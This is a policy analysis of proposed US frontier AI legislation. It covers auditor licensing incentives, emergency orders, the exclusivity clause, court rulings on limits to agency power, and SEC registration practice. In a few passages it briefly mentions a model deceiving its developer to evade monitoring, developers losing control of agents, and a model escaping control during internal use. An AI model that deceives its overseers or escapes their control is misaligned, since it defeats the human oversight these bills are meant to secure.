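The rules for revoking an auditor's licence could nevertheless push auditors towards acting as approvers. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on finding that models the auditor verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. The auditor can keep its licence only by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not apply the remedy, so an auditor that missed the problem would lose its licence even if it had worked carefully.

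An auditor in this position has a reason to recommend more precautions than it thinks necessary. Suppose its licence is worth 100 units and it sees a 5 percent chance of losing it if it clears a model without conditions, an expected loss of 5. If demanding another month of tests would lose the auditor only 2 units of goodwill, it will demand the tests. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. If the demand carries a 10 percent chance of losing a client worth 60 units, the expected loss is 6, and the auditor will clear the model. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how easily a developer can change auditors. If only two or three firms are licensed, a developer might not be able to switch.

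Developers would have good reasons to obey. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of every assessment, so customers would see a bad one. An auditor that finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can also demand an additional assessment at any time, including after a substantial modification to a model. The developer could legally release the model during that assessment, but few companies would want to receive a bad report a week after release.

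Congress could weaken auditors' incentive to demand too much by deleting failed models as a ground for revoking their licences. Auditors would still be accountable for bad auditing, because the bill also requires revocation if an auditor materially departs from its approved plan, loses its independence or uses obsolete methods. But they would have little left to lose if a model failed, since the bill gives them almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

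The bill exempts the assessments and their supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. It directs officials to restrict access to incident reports but does not explicitly exempt them. The bill also does not restrict how officials use the information they receive. They may base an enforcement action or an emergency order on what a developer has filed, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive the incident reports and the auditors' assessments.

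### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary normally begins with a provisional order and may then issue a final one.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination | A written finding that gives facts and reasons |
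| Maximum length | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Review | A hearing at the Commerce Department, if the developer applies within 10 days | The federal district court in Washington, D.C. |
| Publicity | Congress receives a copy within 3 days | Congress receives a copy, and the Secretary publishes a version with any redactions |

These limits would prevent an order from continuing indefinitely on stale evidence, but they allow long interruptions. If a developer applies for a hearing on the day it receives a provisional order, the Secretary has 30 days to decide and the order lapses 7 days later. Applying immediately therefore guarantees only that the order ends about a week sooner. If the Secretary issues a final order on day 45, the restriction can last until day 135 without a new finding, and the bill does not cap the number of renewals. The 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's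 models lasted 18 days, so neither time limit would have shortened it.

At the hearing the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The government therefore bears the burden of proof, as one would expect in a system without licences. But the Secretary also decides the outcome and may choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. They then ask whether the final order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a test under which judges usually defer to an agency's view of the facts. Anthropic's proposal gives developers considerably more protection, because the agency would have to persuade a court before it could stop a model.

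The word "imminent" is also a weaker limit than it seems. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might still give "imminent" some of its ordinary meaning, and Congress could settle the question by requiring the harm itself to be close in time.

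Under another clause, if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before issuing a final order. The clause doesn't require this assessment otherwise, so the agency has an incentive not to publish its methods.

Much of the pressure may come before any order exists. The Secretary must normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. This is fair to the developer, but it also gives officials time to say what they want changed while they can still issue an order. If the developer agrees, there is no order, so the bill requires no publication and no three-day notice to Congress. The Secretary's half-yearly reports to Congress must list orders and hearings but do not expressly have to list the notices sent to developers. Outsiders could therefore see very few orders and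 be unable to tell whether the power was unused or very effective.

### The exclusivity clause

Under section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, "including the President", may limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. The clause covers any action with the purpose or effect of suspending, restricting or conditioning a model's development, deployment or internal use. Officials may not rely on another statute unless it expressly refers to the section. An action that violates the clause is unenforceable, and the developer can sue to stop it.

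The clause applies when imminent catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason for a restriction, so an official can't avoid it just by adding a second justification. But an official who never mentions catastrophe may be able to avoid it, for example by saying that the restriction is meant to keep a model from a foreign rival, or to prevent cyberattacks that would cause less than $1 billion in damage. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was in fact a substantial part of the reason, probably with documents that only the government holds.

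The loose definition of imminent catastrophic risk helps developers. A broad reading gives the Secretary more power to issue emergency orders, but it also bans more actions by other officials. The government would prefer a broad reading when defending an emergency order and a narrow one when defending an export control. A court should give the phrase the same meaning in both cases, so a reading that helps the government in one would hurt it in the other.

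The clause would probably not cover some forms of pressure, however the phrase is read. A refusal to buy a model does not clearly restrict its deployment to anyone else. An informal request is already unenforceable, so declaring it unenforceable adds nothing. The developer could ask a court to declare the request unlawful, but a company that has decided to cooperate will not do that.

Congress could name the powers that officials are most likely to use instead, such as export controls and emergency economic powers, and bar their use to restrict a frontier model's release to the American public. A developer would then not have to prove an official's motive, though the list would miss powers that nobody had thought of. This would be more practical than closing the gap by banning every other federal restriction on a frontier model, whatever the reason, which would go too far because it would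 block ordinary orders against fraud or privacy violations.

### Bills with blocking or approval powers

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it by early December. One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not formally signed on to it, although Trahan said they were still talking.

The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three because it still relies on independent auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model. The revised bill no longer preempts stronger state laws, which also removes a little-noticed limit on licensing. The July bill barred states from imposing new requirements that developers obtain outside certification, registration or other approval related to catastrophic risk before releasing a model. Without that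 provision, a developer could comply with the federal law and still need permission from a state. Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover the exclusivity clause or the one-way thresholds.

So far, these time limits and preemption clauses have not lasted long, even in drafts. The three-year limits proposed in June were gone in July, and the preemption language proposed that month was gone by December.

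The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, is the only one of the three that would require approval before an advanced model is released. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would use independent verification organisations instead of government testing. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising the Trump administration's existing practice. By July that practice already looked like approval from the outside. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. A formal licence would limit developers' freedom more than the FRONTIER Act would. But it could give them a decision to appeal, which they do not have when an official merely asks them to wait.

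Supporters of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development.

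Under the SAFE draft, a developer could in principle release a model that met the standards without waiting for approval, but federal evaluators would be on site and the Secretary could stop the release. Few companies would probably release a model before learning what the evaluators thought, so de facto licensing seems close to inevitable under such a law.

Negotiators on a Senate draft reported in September wanted a duty of care for AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

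Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). A developer that has lost control of its system cannot obey an order to stop it, so even a government with no approval power might want this requirement.

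### Visibility and the power to act

Supporters of these powers argue that reports are not enough if officials cannot act on them. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes this point about the July FRONTIER Act, under which the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not require harm. For example, a developer would have to report that a model had deceived it to evade monitoring if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have to review the report, but neither the Under Secretary nor the Secretary could stop the model unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

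Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues for regulation on the grounds that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. Schiff also cites developers' loss of control over AI agents, and wants the law to require independent monitors inside every AI company, including those that would not volunteer. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act to seek to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

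Ball makes the opposing case in the draft statute's opening findings, which state that courts applying ordinary duties of reasonable care are better suited to a fast-changing technology than "static regulations or licensure", and that prescriptive rules are inappropriate while a technology is young. Published frameworks would support this approach, because an injured person could use them to show a court what the developer had promised. An approval power would also let officials delay harmless models.

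Ball's answer is persuasive for ordinary harms but much weaker for the disasters these bills address, because a lawsuit after a mass-casualty event can't bring back the dead, and the damage may exceed what the company can pay. Some power to act beforehand seems justified if one takes those risks seriously, as Ball does in defining catastrophic risk.

That argument supports a power to block models more clearly than it supports requiring approval. If officials receive timely reports and can stop a dangerous model within hours, they don't need to approve all the safe ones. The case for approval depends on the claim that a later order would come too late. That claim is plausible for published weights, which nobody can recall. It is also plausible for a model that could escape control during internal use, though an approval rule that applied only to public release would miss that danger. For a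 model that runs on the developer's own servers, a blocking power is usually enough if the government notices the problem.

A blocking power can still produce de facto licensing if developers do not know what would trigger it. The SAFE draft would have this problem at first. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, a developer that wanted to know whether its model could face an order would have little guidance except from the officials who could issue one.

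## Court rulings: clauses that deny or narrow an agency's authority

American courts have interpreted clauses like those in the AI bills for decades, mostly in disputes over medicine, guns and mergers. Judges enforced some strictly and read others so narrowly that the clauses had almost no effect.

### Medicare's opening section

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, many doctors feared that a government that paid for medicine would end up directing it. The statute therefore opens with a construction clause, section 1395 of title 42 of the U.S. Code. According to the Social Security Administration's *Prohibition Against Any Federal Interference*, nothing in the Medicare title authorises a federal official to exercise "any supervision or control over the practice of medicine". The clause also protects how providers deliver services and how they choose, keep and pay their staff.

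The same title lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services set requirements that a hospital must meet to receive Medicare money, if the Secretary finds them necessary for patients' health and safety. Hospitals don't have to take part, but few could manage without patients over 65, so the requirements work much like conditions for operating.

The early conditions gave providers some leeway. According to the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*, a provider had to meet the statute's specific requirements but only needed to be free of serious deficiencies under the others. By 2020 the conditions specified how soon after admission someone must examine a patient, how hospitals obtain and transplant organs, and which tasks a doctor may delegate to a nurse practitioner. One required dieticians to have 900 hours of supervised practice. A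 government could hardly write such rules without exercising some control over how hospitals deliver care.

In November 2021 the Secretary added a condition that staff be vaccinated against COVID-19 unless they qualified for an exemption. A facility that refused risked fines, loss of payment for new patients and finally expulsion from the programme. Two district courts blocked the rule. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court lifted the injunctions by a 5–4 vote.

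In an unsigned opinion, the majority dealt with section 1395 in two sentences, quoting it and then answering that the challengers' reading would make nearly all of the long-standing conditions illegal. The states had weakened their case at oral argument, when Missouri's lawyer agreed that the Secretary could require hospital employees to wear gloves and wash their hands in a particular way. If section 1395 allows a federal rule on hand-washing, there is no obvious reason in its text to forbid one on vaccines.

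The result is defensible because the conditions bind institutions, and section 1395 may still stop an official from dictating a particular patient's treatment. But the Court did not explain how to distinguish the two, an omission that JD Supra's *CMS Vaccine Mandate Upheld* criticizes. The ruling only suspended the injunctions while appeals continued, and the justices declined to hear the case again in October 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Missouri v. Biden* (2022).

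The argument based on section 1395 failed largely because of the section's age. On a literal reading, the government had been violating it for half a century, and enforcing that reading in 2022 would have disrupted the whole programme. Each unchallenged condition had become evidence of what the statute allowed. The same could happen to a clause in an AI law. If federal agencies attach release conditions to their AI contracts and developers accept them for ten years, a developer that then objects will be told that its reading would make ten years of contracts unlawful.

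### The bar on regulating medical practice

The FDA works under a similar clause with a very different record. In 1997, Congress added section 396 of title 21, which provides that nothing in the food and drug statute shall "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient. A doctor may therefore use such a device for a purpose the FDA has never reviewed.

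In March 2020 the FDA banned devices that deliver electric shocks to the skin to stop people from injuring themselves or attacking others. It cited burns and post-traumatic stress, among other harms. Only one American institution, the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, still used the devices. The FDA left similar devices legal for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking.

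The centre and relatives of its residents sued, and in July 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled for them two to one. The statute let the FDA ban a device that posed an unreasonable and substantial risk. The majority held that this power covered only a complete ban. It reasoned that banning only one use would tell practitioners how to treat their patients, which section 396 forbids. The dissenting judge thought it odd that an agency that could ban a device completely could not take the milder step of banning its most dangerous use.

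Congress accepted that objection in December 2022, less than eighteen months after the ruling, when it amended the statute as part of a large spending act. The FDA may now ban a device for particular uses, and a device under such a ban no longer counts as "legally marketed" for those uses, so section 396 does not protect it. The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024.

Section 396 did better in court than section 1395 partly because it describes a specific act. A judge can tell whether a doctor is administering a legally marketed device to a patient, whereas "supervision or control" is a matter of degree. The FDA also had no fifty-year record of use-by-use bans for a ruling to disturb. Neither advantage helped in Congress. The centre was a lone and very unpopular beneficiary, and Congress could give the FDA what it wanted by adding a few words to the definition the clause depended on. A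 clause that protects "lawfully released" AI models would have the same weakness, because a later amendment could change what makes a release lawful without changing the clause itself.

### The ban on a firearms registry

Congress can also avoid questions of interpretation by forbidding an agency to write a certain rule. American gun dealers keep their own records of sales. To trace a gun found at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the manufacturer, then the wholesaler, then the dealer. Gun owners' groups have long feared that the ATF would gather these records into a national list of owners.

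Since 1986, section 926(a) of title 18 has barred new rules that would require gun dealers to send the records they must keep to a government facility, or that would set up "any system for the registration of firearms", their owners or their sales. An older spending rider, which is a restriction attached to an agency's funding, denies the ATF money to consolidate or centralise dealers' records. Congress first enacted it in the late 1970s.

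No national registry of ordinary guns exists today, so the ban has achieved its main aim. But courts have let the ATF collect a good deal of information short of a registry. In 2011 the agency ordered dealers in four states on the Mexican border to report anyone who, within five business days, bought two or more semi-automatic rifles of certain types. The industry's trade association sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2013. The court reasoned that the order did not create a national registry because it reached only about 7 percent of licensed dealers and a small number of their sales.

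In 2000 the same court had taken a similar view of a separate registry ban in the 1993 law on background checks, allowing the FBI to keep records of approved gun purchases for up to six months to audit the system. Congress then shortened the period to 24 hours through another spending law. Congress thus strengthened a limit that judges had read narrowly, the reverse of what happened with the shock devices. The gun lobby was large and organised, while the Rotenberg centre had few supporters, which probably explains more of the difference than the wording does.

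The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also enforces the spending rider. In 2016 GAO examined four ATF record systems and found that the agency had not always complied. The clear breach involved Access 2000, a system that lets the ATF search the records of participating manufacturers and wholesalers by serial number. GAO did not object to the arrangement for companies still in business, which control their own data. But when some companies closed, the ATF kept their data together on its own server. GAO concluded that this was the consolidation Congress had forbidden, and the ATF deleted the data.

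GAO found that a much larger collection complied with the rider. Dealers that close must by law send their paper records to the ATF, which stores them as scanned images that staff cannot search by a buyer's name. Because of the rider, an employee tracing a gun has to page through the images, which is slow. The agency built its system around the restriction, which is better evidence that a limit works than a victory in court.

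For AI, the most useful feature of these restrictions is that an auditor can check compliance without waiting for a complaint. For example, a rider could deny an agency money for "reviewing, scoring or commenting on" a safety filing before release, and an auditor could compare that restriction with the work staff actually did. The drawback is that legislators might regret the rider if a filing contained something alarming and staff were barred from reviewing it.

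### Enlarging a form

An agency with no power to approve anything can still require more and more paperwork. The best recent test of limits on such requirements concerns mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for thirty days. The Act lets the FTC decide what the notification must contain, but only if the information is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether the deal may violate antitrust law.

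The first form dates from 1978 and changed little for decades. In 2023 the FTC proposed 34 new categories of information, and in October 2024 it adopted about 20 of them, including the reasons for the deal and descriptions of where the companies compete. The agency estimated that the average time to complete a filing would rise from 37 hours to 105. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued.

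The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule on 12 February 2026 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). The judge read "necessary and appropriate" as limiting the agency's authority, following a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on power plants and a 2023 ruling by the Fifth Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers Texas) that rejected mandatory GPS trackers on fishing boats. Under those precedents, a rule's benefits must "reasonably outweigh" its costs.

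The FTC valued each of the 68 extra hours at $583, or $39,644 per filing. Companies made 3,515 filings in fiscal 2023, so the yearly cost would be about $139.3 million. The Chamber argued that the true figure was far higher, but the judge did not need to decide that because the FTC lost even under its own estimate.

The FTC claimed that the longer form would catch illegal mergers and save its staff time, but its lawyers could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped. They relied on a study of hospital mergers that had later raised prices, but the same study showed that the agency had investigated those mergers in depth. The agency had therefore spotted them using the old form and failed to act on what it learned. As for staff time, the agencies look closely at only about 8 percent of filings, while the new form burdened every filer. The judge also found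 that the FTC had not properly explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives, such as asking for extra material only when a deal looked suspicious.

The judge cancelled the rule for all filers, including companies that had not sued. On 19 March the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend that decision during the appeal, and the old form came back. Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* (2026) reports that the agency would still accept the longer form from anyone who chose to use it. Within a week the FTC (2026) and the Justice Department asked the public whether the longer form had served its purpose. In May the appeals court put the case on hold until 31 December 2026, and the agencies hoped to propose a revised form by then (Bromley, English and Todaro, *HSR Update*, 2026), so the court may never rule on the appeal.

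The ruling helped companies, but only after they had used the longer form for about thirteen months, starting in February 2025, and it did not refund their legal fees. Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026) tells clients that officials may still informally ask for more information during the waiting period, and suggests that companies with riskier deals consider volunteering extra detail at the start.

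The American Antitrust Institute argues in its *AAI Letter re HSR Rule Litigation* (2026) that the decision would stop the FTC from making the rules it needs for both competition and consumer protection, and would draw more challenges to the same Texas court. The objection has some merit. A form is supposed to reveal problems the agency doesn't know about, so asking for examples of what the old form missed is partly asking for information the agency lacked. But the FTC invited that request by asserting, without giving details, that it had compared past deals and found cases where better information would have changed its decisions.

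A cost-benefit limit like this one restrains an agency much less when a handful of companies must file than when thousands must. Suppose that ten AI developers each make five filings a year, and that a longer form adds the same $39,644 to each. The total is about $2 million a year, compared with $139.3 million for mergers. The longer form would cover its cost if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The agency might have no past disaster to cite as proof, but it would have a much smaller cost to justify.

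Developers would have a better argument if they pointed to delay. The power-plant ruling, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, counts "any disadvantage" as a cost, and a month's delay to a leading model can easily lose more than $2 million in sales. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to update the minimum requirements for safety frameworks as "necessary or appropriate". An official could argue that "or" loosens the limit, since a change would need to satisfy only one of the two words. That argument would be slightly risky because the Supreme Court has said that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. Congress could avoid the dispute by changing "or" to "and".

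### What courts do without a special clause

Two general doctrines now protect companies from agencies that stretch their powers, even when a statute has no clause against it. One comes from *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear statutes. An agency that claimed a vague filing duty let it withhold acceptance would now have to show that this was the best reading of the law, whereas before a reasonable reading was enough.

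*Loper Bright* leaves intact the powers that Congress granted in broad terms. When a statute leaves a matter to an agency's discretion, often with a word such as "appropriate", judges ask whether the agency stayed within the limits of that grant and reasoned sensibly. The merger ruling cites *Loper Bright* but rests mainly on the two earlier decisions about costs. *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts when they interpret state law, so New York law determines how far the state's judges defer to its new AI office.

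The major questions doctrine is stricter. An agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court invoked the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* to invalidate the Clean Power Plan, a programme to cut power plants' carbon emissions (Brannon, Bowers and Foster, Congressional Research Service, 2022).

Two rulings from January 2022 show that a general doctrine can limit an agency much more than a specific clause can. On the day it allowed the vaccine rule for hospitals, the Court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that would have made employers with at least 100 workers require vaccination or weekly tests. The blocked rule covered some 84 million people. No clause denied the agency power over vaccination, but the majority objected that nothing in the statute plainly authorised so broad a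 public-health measure and that the agency had never imposed one like it. The hospital rule was challenged under a clause limiting federal authority, but it survived because the Secretary had imposed similar conditions for decades.

A federal agency that announced a licensing rule for AI models under a disclosure law would very likely lose in court. Mark and Scher, who favour an approval requirement, conclude that creating one would take new legislation. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) likewise predicts that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme with no plausible statutory basis. A non-approval clause is therefore mostly redundant against a formal licensing rule. It also adds little where Congress clearly grants a power to restrict models, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would.

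These doctrines have gaps where they matter most for AI. Judges normally apply them under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court, but the President is not an agency under that Act. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. The Commerce Department used this kind of export-control power against Anthropic's models in 2026. A company that faces an export control can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but both arguments are much harder to win than the one that defeated the merger form.

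Voluntary arrangements are even harder to challenge in court. The essay in Just Security points out that the June 2026 executive order invokes no statute and imposes no duty, so officials and a few large companies can develop the rules for early access to models outside ordinary rulemaking. A judge then has no rule to strike down, and if the leading companies like the arrangement, there is no plaintiff.

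Courts can sometimes judge an agency's actions by their effect rather than their form. The FDA repeatedly refused to approve flavoured e-cigarettes without issuing a rule against them. The Fifth Circuit held that the refusals amounted to a rule, which the agency should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. A developer might similarly argue that repeated requests to delay launches amount to an unwritten licensing rule. This would be harder to prove, because the e-cigarette companies had written refusals and a developer might have only its notes of a phone call.

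A developer could also make a First Amendment argument. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing someone's speech. But the developer would first have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is speech. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and the weights are what a developer releases.

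Even when an agency applies pressure openly, a company may have nothing to challenge in court. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies that fighting the agency's new policy of challenging mergers only in federal court risked making "your life more difficult". A company can ignore such a remark without breaking any law, but it will probably first consider how doing so could affect its next merger.

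### Wording and remedies

The clauses that succeeded in binding agencies describe an official's act, such as writing a rule that moves records to a government building. Section 1395 instead describes a relationship, "supervision or control", which nearly every regulation involves to some degree. The word "licensing" has the same defect, because an official who asks for another week of tests can sincerely deny that the request is a licence. A better clause for an AI law would bar officials from delaying a release or making it depend on a response to a filing. It should also cover contracts and grants, because Medicare's conditions grew through payment.

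A limit's placement in a statute also matters. "Necessary and appropriate" is part of the sentence that gives the FTC its power over the form, so the judge had to apply it to decide the case. A construction clause in a separate section is easier to disregard. Drafters who worry about growing filings could put the limit in the grant of authority itself, for instance by letting an agency require only information that developers already hold and that the agency needs to identify a listed risk.

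Someone must also be willing to enforce a clause in court. In the merger case, associations sued on behalf of members they identified only by pseudonym, and the judge accepted this. A company could benefit from the suit without the FTC learning its name. For an AI developer that depends on an agency's goodwill, this protection may matter more than how the clause is worded. The American Antitrust Institute also objects to the judge's acceptance of pseudonyms, because it lets plaintiffs proceed without showing that the rule directly affects them or their members. Anonymity would offer less protection in AI, where an official could guess which of five or six large developers had complained.

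The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a federal rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court limits relief to the plaintiffs, a rival's victory will not protect a developer that is afraid to sue. An AI statute could settle the question by requiring a court that finds a violation to set the rule aside for all developers.

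The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause depends on a developer going to court. The firearms rider suggests a remedy for informal pressure that doesn't need a plaintiff. Congress could also require officials to log every contact with a developer about an unreleased model and let GAO inspect the logs. GAO works slowly, so its report would come too late to unblock any particular launch. But officials might be more careful about what they asked for if they knew an auditor would read the log, and Congress would learn about requests that developers had kept quiet about.

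## Filing records: securities offerings and dietary supplements

Two American filing laws have had non-approval rules for decades, and companies behave very differently under them. A company that sells new securities almost always waits for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to finish reviewing its filing, although the statute would let it proceed after 20 days. A maker of dietary supplements needs nothing more from the FDA after a 75-day wait, and many seem never to file.

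### Disclosure instead of merit review

Kansas passed the first comprehensive state securities law in 1911, and most other states followed. Under the stricter laws, an official could bar an offering as unfair or too risky, a power lawyers call merit review. An early draft of the Securities Act of 1933 would have given federal officials a similar power, but Congress chose disclosure. Under the Act, a company that wants to sell securities to the public files a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. It may not complete any sales until the statement takes effect.

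Section 23 of the Act is a non-approval clause. Under *Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code, the fact that a statement has been filed, has taken effect, or has no order against it does not count as a finding that the statement is accurate or that the SEC has approved the security. The section also makes it unlawful to tell a prospective buyer otherwise, so it restrains sellers rather than only informing readers, as a bare non-approval clause would.

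Under section 8 of the Act (*15 USC 77h*), a statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the SEC allows it. If the statement contains a material falsehood or omission, the SEC can suspend it with a stop order after notice and a hearing. The SEC cannot issue a stop order merely because it considers the investment bad.

### How companies gave up the 20 days

In practice a company goes through a sequence that the Act does not require.

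1. The company puts a *delaying amendment* on the cover of its filing. Under the SEC's Rule 473, which SEC's *Delaying amendments* reproduces, this paragraph counts as a new amendment on whatever dates are necessary to keep the statement from taking effect. The 20 days therefore never run out. A filing by the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel shows the standard wording.
2. The SEC's staff decide whether to review the filing. They review selectively, according to SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), and concentrate on disclosures that seem to break the rules or are unclear. A company's first public offering practically always gets a review.
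3. The staff send a comment letter and the company answers, usually by revising its text. The SEC notes that this may take several rounds, and that the letters give the staff's position, not the Commission's official view.
4. Once it has resolved all the comments, the company asks the SEC to declare the statement effective. Lawyers call this a request for acceleration.
5. The staff declare the statement effective, and the company sets its price and sells.

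A normal review takes longer than the 20-day statutory period. Dunshee (2025), in *Your Post-Shutdown IPO Roadmap*, says the staff's first response usually takes 27 to 30 days. A company that let the 20 days run could therefore be selling shares a week before the first comments arrived. The pace has hardly changed since the late 1990s. An audit by the SEC's inspector general found that the staff sent comments within 30 days on about 88 percent of the fully reviewed filings in a sample from 1996 and 1997.

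Companies wait partly because they fear a stop order. Davis Polk's *IPOs and other public offerings during the government shutdown* (2025) explains that they rarely remove the delaying amendment because the SEC might issue one if it has not finished its review. Even an order later overturned could scare off investors during a sale.

Companies also want the staff to declare their registration statements effective because of how they set prices. A company normally sets its price at the last moment, after hearing what investors will pay. The SEC's Rule 430A lets it leave the final price out of the registration statement until then, but only if the staff declare the statement effective. A company on the 20-day route would have to name a price on the first day and hope that the market did not move, because an amendment to change the price would restart the 20 days.

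Acceleration began as help for companies. In 1940, Congress gave the SEC the power to shorten the waiting period, after companies had found that every correction restarted it. But a company that will need the SEC to shorten the wait has a reason to cooperate with the agency throughout the process.

Companies probably wait partly for their own benefit, not just because of pressure. They are liable to investors for false statements whether or not the staff have read them, so a comment letter is also a free check by experts. Section 23 doesn't affect any of these motives.

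Companies waived the 20-day limit, though it was never repealed. The same could happen to OpenAI's proposed deadline for CAISI evaluations if developers were allowed to extend it, because an agency running late could ask for more time and few developers would want to refuse. Congress could forbid extensions, but officials short of time might then object to more models as a precaution.

### The shutdown of 2025

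Most of the federal government closed for lack of funding from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and companies no longer knew how long they would have to wait for the SEC. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Implications of Government Shutdown on Securities Transactions* (2025) reports that SEC staff announced on 30 September that they would neither review nor accelerate registration statements during the closure. Companies could still use the 20-day route, which Latham & Watkins' *SEC Shutdown* calls a key tool during a closure that companies do not normally use.

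On 9 October the staff also dealt with the pricing problem. Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025) describes new guidance that let companies on the 20-day route use Rule 430A and so file with a price range. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, publicly endorsed the route and later called it "the method Congress originally intended".

Lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb searched the main registration forms for the wording that starts the 20-day period. *Taking the Plunge* (Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee, 2025) reports 132 filings with that wording between 1 October and 6 November.

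| Type of offering | Filings |
|---|---|
| Resale of shares by existing investors | 51 |
| Ordinary initial public offering (IPO) | 30 |
| IPO of a shell company formed to buy another business | 20 |
| Further sale of shares by a public company | 10 |
| Direct listing | 2 |
| Other | 19 |

The vast majority of filings on the same forms kept the delaying amendment. Those that dropped it tended to face little risk of staff objections. Almost half were resales or further sales, mostly by small companies that were already public and whose filings the staff often do not review. About 73 percent of the 132 were amendments to earlier filings, so many of the companies may already have dealt with the staff's first comments.

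MapLight Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, was apparently the first operating company to price an IPO during a shutdown. It filed with a fixed price on 6 October, its registration statement took effect on 25 October, and its shares began trading two days later. It raised $258.9 million, including a private sale. *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025) notes that MapLight had made its filing public on 19 September, which suggests that SEC staff had few comments left. By 20 October, seven companies had taken the same route, according to Insurance Journal's *Shutdown Stalemate Brings IPO Holdouts Off the Sidelines* (2025). One of them, the travel-software company Navan, raised $923 million on 30 October. Magnum Ice Cream chose to postpone, Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s ‘Make IPOs Great Again’ Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block* reports.

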